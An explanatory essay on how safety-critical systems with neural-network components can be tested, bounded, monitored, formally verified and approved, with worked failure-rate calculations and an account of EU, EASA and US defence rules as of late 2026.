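Conventional safety software starts from written requirements, such as "if oil pressure falls below 2 bar, light the warning lamp within one second". An engineer can point to the code that meets each requirement and to the tests that check it. Engineers also check that every line of code serves some requirement, so that the program does nothing unexpected. The coding rules for the Joint Strike Fighter, a US combat aircraft, even ban code that could never run, according to *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017).

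Neither kind of tracing works for a trained network. Suppose the forklift must detect any person within five metres. No identifiable group of weights does only this, because the same weights also process boxes, shadows and reflections. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. If none of the examples shows a person crouching, the specification omits that case, and no one can discover the omission by reading the weights. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes a dataset as, at best, an incomplete description of the problem.

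Training also gives rare events little weight. If crouching people appear in one training image in 100,000, a network that misses all of them can still be 99.999% accurate. A written requirement to detect people would apply equally to those who are crouching.

According to Lyons and colleagues, another obstacle is that some aviation standards imply that safety-critical software must always give the same output for the same input. This requirement matters less than it seems, because an image classifier with fixed weights can meet it and still misclassify crouching people every time.

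### What a test record can show

Engineers who can't trace requirements to code can still run the system and count its failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for N hours without failing is e^(−λN). This chance falls to 5% when λN is about 3. So after N hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that:

failure rate < 3/N

According to the National Academies, a common baseline error rate for safety-critical systems is one in a billion. In civil aviation, this usually means one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

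| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, running nonstop | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the last row would then require 4.7 billion hours.

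The National Academies contrast the one-in-a-billion baseline with the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on a standard test, and conclude that machine learning alone can't close the gap. The two figures measure different things, since many of the classifier's errors would be harmless, such as confusing two breeds of dog, while the baseline concerns errors that can kill. Even so, the gap is enormous, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second gives a classifier 36,000 chances an hour to make a mistake.

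A test record also applies only while the system and its environment stay the same, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Suppose 1,000 machines run nonstop and the developer replaces the model every three months. Each version accumulates about 2.2 million hours, so even with no failures, the developer could not show that the failure rate is below about 1.4 per million hours. The developer can rerun old tests on each new version, but two versions can still behave very differently on cases outside the tests, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their classifiers.

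If the environment changes in a known way, engineers can partly correct for it. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, divide the possible conditions into regions, measure the success rate in each, and weight it by how often the region will occur in use:

success rate in use = sum over regions of (region's share of use × success rate in that region)

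Suppose a vehicle's vision system fails on one journey in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. In a city where it rains heavily on 1% of journeys, the system fails on about 2 journeys in 10,000. In a city where it rains heavily on 15% of journeys, it fails on about 16 in 10,000. The calculation works only if engineers have grouped journeys by the factors the errors depend on. If the failures come from one type of camera and nobody recorded which type each vehicle used, engineers won't find the problem in weather records.

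Engineers can claim more from a short test if they have other evidence. Suppose reviews of a model's data and training make them 90% confident that it fails on at most one demand in a million. A demand is an occasion when the model has to act. The model then handles 5,000 demands without failing. From the test alone, they could claim only that it fails on fewer than 600 demands in a million.

Zhao and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence by assuming the worst about whatever the engineers haven't ruled out. The worst case is a model that fails about once in 5,000 demands, which is often enough to be dangerous but rare enough to leave a 37% chance of passing the test. Averaging over the possibilities gives about 9 failures per million demands. If the engineers were only 50% confident beforehand, the answer would be nearly 60 per million. The result depends heavily on their initial confidence,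 and how to justify that confidence for a neural network is still an open problem.

### Narrowing the operating domain

An operating domain is the set of conditions under which people may use a system. Keeping it small excludes some failures and makes the remaining conditions easier to test.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated robot towards a goal up to 50 inches away while avoiding a moving obstacle. In 100,000 random tests, it succeeded 90.35% of the time, failed harmlessly 4.18% of the time, and hit the obstacle 5.47% of the time. All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

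An engineer could therefore allow only goals up to 38 inches away, which would rule out about a quarter of the tasks. None of the roughly 76,000 remaining tests had a collision, which suggests a collision rate below 4 in 100,000. But the engineer would have chosen the limit after seeing the results, so fresh tests would have to confirm it.

Three numbers completely describe each of the robot's tests: the obstacle's speed, when it starts moving, and the distance to the goal. A rule for real roads, however, such as "dry motorways in daylight", does not account for low sun, fresh tar or a mattress in the road. The National Academies note that methods for recognising unfamiliar conditions assume the training data already vary in every way that matters, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

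Physical barriers avoid part of the problem of approving a system whose model is unpredictable. A fence that keeps people out of a warehouse aisle works even if the forklift's model was never trained on examples of people crouching. The fence also limits where the forklift can be useful, and someone has to keep the gate shut.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches a model in use and hands over to a safe fallback when a limit is crossed. The rate of dangerous failures is then:

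dangerous failures per hour = model failures per hour × share that the monitor misses

If the model fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, dangerous failures occur once in a million hours. This assumes that the fallback always works and that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model does.

The second assumption is often false. Zhao and colleagues warn that a difficult case is likely to make both a main system and its backup fail. Suppose 1% of the model's failures happen in fog so thick that the monitor misses them all. The combined failure rate rises to about 11 per million hours, even though the monitor catches 99.9% of the other failures. The National Academies suggest adding radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because these sensors can work when a camera fails. A second network trained on the same pictures would be a much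 weaker safeguard.

Monitors also need a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, engineers would have to watch it catch about 3,000 in a row. If the model fails once every 1,000 hours, waiting for that many natural failures would take about 3 million hours, as long as directly showing a rate of one failure per million hours. A monitor saves testing time only if engineers can deliberately provoke failures that resemble those in use, or if the monitor is simple enough for them to prove that it works.

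O'Brien and colleagues used the collisions from their tests to build a safety function. In one example, it reduced harmful failures by a factor of 700 while the robot still usually succeeded. A reduction of that size would lower a collision rate of 5.47% to about 8 collisions in 100,000 tasks, which is still far above one in a billion.

A monitor that raises too many false alarms can also lose its value. Suppose it raises one every 100 hours, which is ten for each real failure. If operators come to dismiss one alarm in ten without looking, the share of failures that get through rises from 0.1% to about 10%, and dangerous failures become 100 times as common. If the monitor acts automatically, operators can't dismiss its alarms, but each false alarm stops the forklift, and managers under pressure to ship goods may switch the monitor off.

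Approval also depends on the system's fallback. A forklift can usually stop safely, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. It needs a second way to keep flying, and engineers have to show that this is safe too.

### Proofs about small networks

A test shows what a network does with one input, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two internal units and an output y:

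a = max(0, 2x + 1), b = max(0, x), y = a − b

Over this range of inputs, a lies between 1 and 3, and b between 0 and 1. So y can't be lower than 1 − 1 = 0, which proves that the output is never negative.

This quick method can also fail to prove true statements. In fact y equals x + 1, so it never falls below 1. But the method can't even prove that y stays above 0.5, because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, which never occur together. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call such methods incomplete. Incomplete methods handle larger networks better than complete ones do, but sometimes give no answer.

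A complete method can split the problem into cases by whether each internal unit is on or off. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work can still take a very long time.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Its original design looked up the best advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks, with 300 internal units each, to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verification program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. For example, they proved that a network would never output "clear of conflict" within a specified range of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The program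 also found a situation in which one network violated a different property.

The proofs answered some of the usual objections to neural networks, because they covered every input in the specified range and didn't require anyone to explain the weights. But ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to this approach because its inputs were quantities such as distance, angle and speed. Engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a formula, whereas nobody can write a formula that picks out every picture containing a person.

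For image classifiers, researchers usually prove only that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will change its label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show why this is useful with a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. A proof could rule out such errors for a given picture, but it wouldn't cover other pictures or show that the original label was right. The National Academies want more research on applying these methods to larger networks.

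### Checking the output instead of the model

An engineer doesn't need to predict a model's outputs if something reliable can reject the bad ones. For example, a language model can write a proof that a program never crashes with a memory error, and a proof checker can reject the proof if it is invalid.

In a machine-checked proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a separate program checks each step. The checker doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. If the model succeeds on one attempt in five, it has an 89% chance of producing at least one valid proof in ten independent attempts. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so the model's unpredictability can make finding a proof take longer but doesn't cause a false one to be accepted.

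People still have to choose the right thing to prove. A proof that covers inputs up to a certain size doesn't rule out a crash on larger ones, and a program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong dose of a drug. The checker could also contain a bug, though engineers can inspect it far more easily than they can inspect a language model.

Engineers can check some physical actions in a similar way. If a model suggests a new heading for an aircraft, a conventional program can calculate whether the aircraft would keep the required distance from other aircraft on their predicted paths. The check is only as accurate as those predictions, but engineers already know how to test them.

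Many important outputs have no such check. If a program could reliably tell whether a model had diagnosed cancer correctly, a hospital would use that program to make the diagnosis. Output checking works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise.

### A person as the fallback

Regulators have often relied on a person to deal with whatever the tests missed. Lyons and colleagues write that approval of civil aircraft relies heavily on the pilot, including the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft, to handle risks in untested conditions. They think this limits the benefits of autonomy, because a person who must be ready to take over everything can't be responsible for many machines.

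A person can be a fallback only if they have time to act. A driver going 30 metres per second who needs eight seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer will travel 240 metres in that time. The person also needs information that doesn't come from the failed component. A supervisor watching a screen on which the model marks pedestrians may miss a pedestrian the model didn't mark.

The supervisor's workload also matters. Suppose one person supervises 20 delivery vehicles, each of which needs help for six minutes every ten hours. The supervisor is busy for 12 minutes of every hour, so about one request in five has to wait. A delay may be acceptable when a road is blocked, but not when a vehicle is stuck on a railway crossing. In fog, all 20 vehicles may need help at once.

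Even an attentive supervisor adds only limited safety. If a system fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine in ten of those failures, one will still get through every 10,000 hours. Anyone who claims a much larger reduction should have to show it in trials with the kind of people who will do the job. The trials should test them after months of uneventful work, because supervisors can lose the skills they need to take over.

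The National Academies point out that medicine already accepts learned models as decision aids for a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. In many other safety-critical fields, developers have to show that a system is safe without human intervention before anyone uses it. So a model that a hospital may use as a decision aid could still be unacceptable for controlling a vehicle's brakes.

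### What the rules required in late 2026

The National Academies' report is advisory and describes practice at the end of 2024. It concludes that general guidance on AI isn't enough for safety-critical systems. The committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after accidents. It also recommends reviewing plans to deploy these systems much as ethics boards review experiments on people.

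The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, safety components in transport infrastructure and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy and known risks.
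- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own over-reliance, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve robustness.

None of these articles sets a maximum failure rate or requires anyone to foresee every output. The first two will appeal to people who think operators must be able to anticipate what a model will do, and the third to those who prefer tested limits.

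These requirements did not yet apply in late 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, but the rest were still in development, so manufacturers could not yet look up how much accuracy counts as "appropriate".

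The 2026 regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. The definition covers AI systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not those intended solely to assist users, improve performance or add convenience. Ståhl and Romani fear that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition seems to include an emergency brake, since it is meant to prevent collisions. Driver aids are harder to classify, because a company could sell one as a convenience while drivers depend on it for safety.

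*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the separate routes for aircraft and machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI in machinery to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. In aviation, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to those requirements. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released a non-binding concept paper that extended its guidance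 to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from elsewhere or be absent.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also required realistic testing, controls that trained operators can understand, and senior review of some weapons before development and again before fielding. Like the AI Act, it set no single failure rate for every system.

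Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a way to organise the evidence for military AI. Most of them worked in the Defense Department's AI office, but the framework is not department policy. Developers would start with the claim that a system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. They would support this with smaller claims and evidence for each. For the forklift, one claim might be that the camera detects people in the warehouse's lighting, and another that the brake engages if the camera fails. Developers would have to renew the evidence when the model or its surroundings changed.

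This restores some of what engineers lose when they can't trace requirements to code. A reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim without knowing what each weight does. But a well-organised argument can leave out the crouching person, so the method depends on reviewers who look hard for missing claims.

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) criticise a scale that US defence officials use to judge whether new technology is ready. It runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A model could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in a realistic setting, then fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey would also assess the model's data, its alignment with commanders' intentions, the evidence for confidence in it, its governance, and its operators' readiness. These additions are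 sensible, but several rest on judgement, and Browne and Bailey admit that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible.

### How approval shapes adoption

Unpredictability can slow adoption even if every operator is eager to use a model, because someone still has to produce the evidence for approval. Kapusta and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of many military AI systems to uncertainty about development, testing, purchasing and requirements. They add that operators and commanders may be reluctant to trust recommendations that nobody can explain. Browne and Bailey expect leaders not to adopt systems that are routinely unreliable. Neither paper measures how much of the delay comes from each cause, so a slow purchase is weak evidence that the intended users distrust a model.

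The rules favour starting with advisory roles. EASA began with systems that assist or cooperate with people, and one of the ten finalists in its 2026 competition for AI projects was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options. Its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. An advisory role makes approval easier because the operator takes on part of the safety task. But an approved tool may bring little benefit if operators ignore its advice, as the breast radiologists mostly did, and operators who follow the advice without thinking no longer provide the safeguard that justified the approval.

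Advisory use can also produce evidence for giving the model a larger role. A developer can record what the model would have done and compare this with what happened, as hurricane forecasters can after every storm. This comparison is harder when the operator's action changes the result. If a pilot turns early, nobody can observe whether the model's later turn would have been safe.

After that, companies tend to expand use through bounded tasks, such as one route or one warehouse. Zhao and colleagues describe fielding a system under restrictions when the evidence is insufficient, and relaxing them as confidence grows. A simple formula shows why this should be gradual. If every possible failure probability seemed equally likely at the start, then after n successful hours the chance of getting through another t hours without a failure is:

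(n + 1)/(n + t + 1)

After 1,000 successful hours, the chance of operating without failure is 91% for the next 100 hours, 50% for the next 1,000, and 9% for the next 10,000. A company that expands tenfold overnight therefore relies on much more than its record. Zhao and colleagues warn that the starting assumption behind formulas like this one can make the results dangerously optimistic, so expansion may have to be slower still. Significant updates to the model add to the delay because each one weakens the evidence from earlier use.

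Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose a service run by people causes 100 deaths a year, and an opaque replacement would probably cause 60. If the replacement is that good, each year of delay leads to 40 more deaths. But if there is also a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw and would cause 400 deaths a year, its expected toll is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 400 = 128 deaths a year. A full switch would then be a mistake, even though the replacement is probably safer.

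A trial on 5% of the service could largely settle within a year whether the system is flawed. It would cause about 3 deaths if the system were good and about 20 if it were flawed, compared with 5 if people kept running that part. A regulator who refused the trial would avoid the risk of 15 extra deaths but might never learn that the system could prevent 40 a year across the whole service. The trial is more important when the model is opaque, because engineers can't rule out the flaw by inspecting it.

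Whether a system is approved can depend as much on the standard as on the evidence. Researchers have studied a standard that would require self-driving cars to be 100 times safer than the average human driver. Under such a rule, a car that was only ten times safer would stay off the road, and people would die in crashes it could have prevented. A standard of one failure in a billion hours makes sense for aircraft parts because existing parts already meet it. For tasks that people often get wrong, a better test would be whether the whole system, including its monitors and operators, causes less harm than what it replaces.
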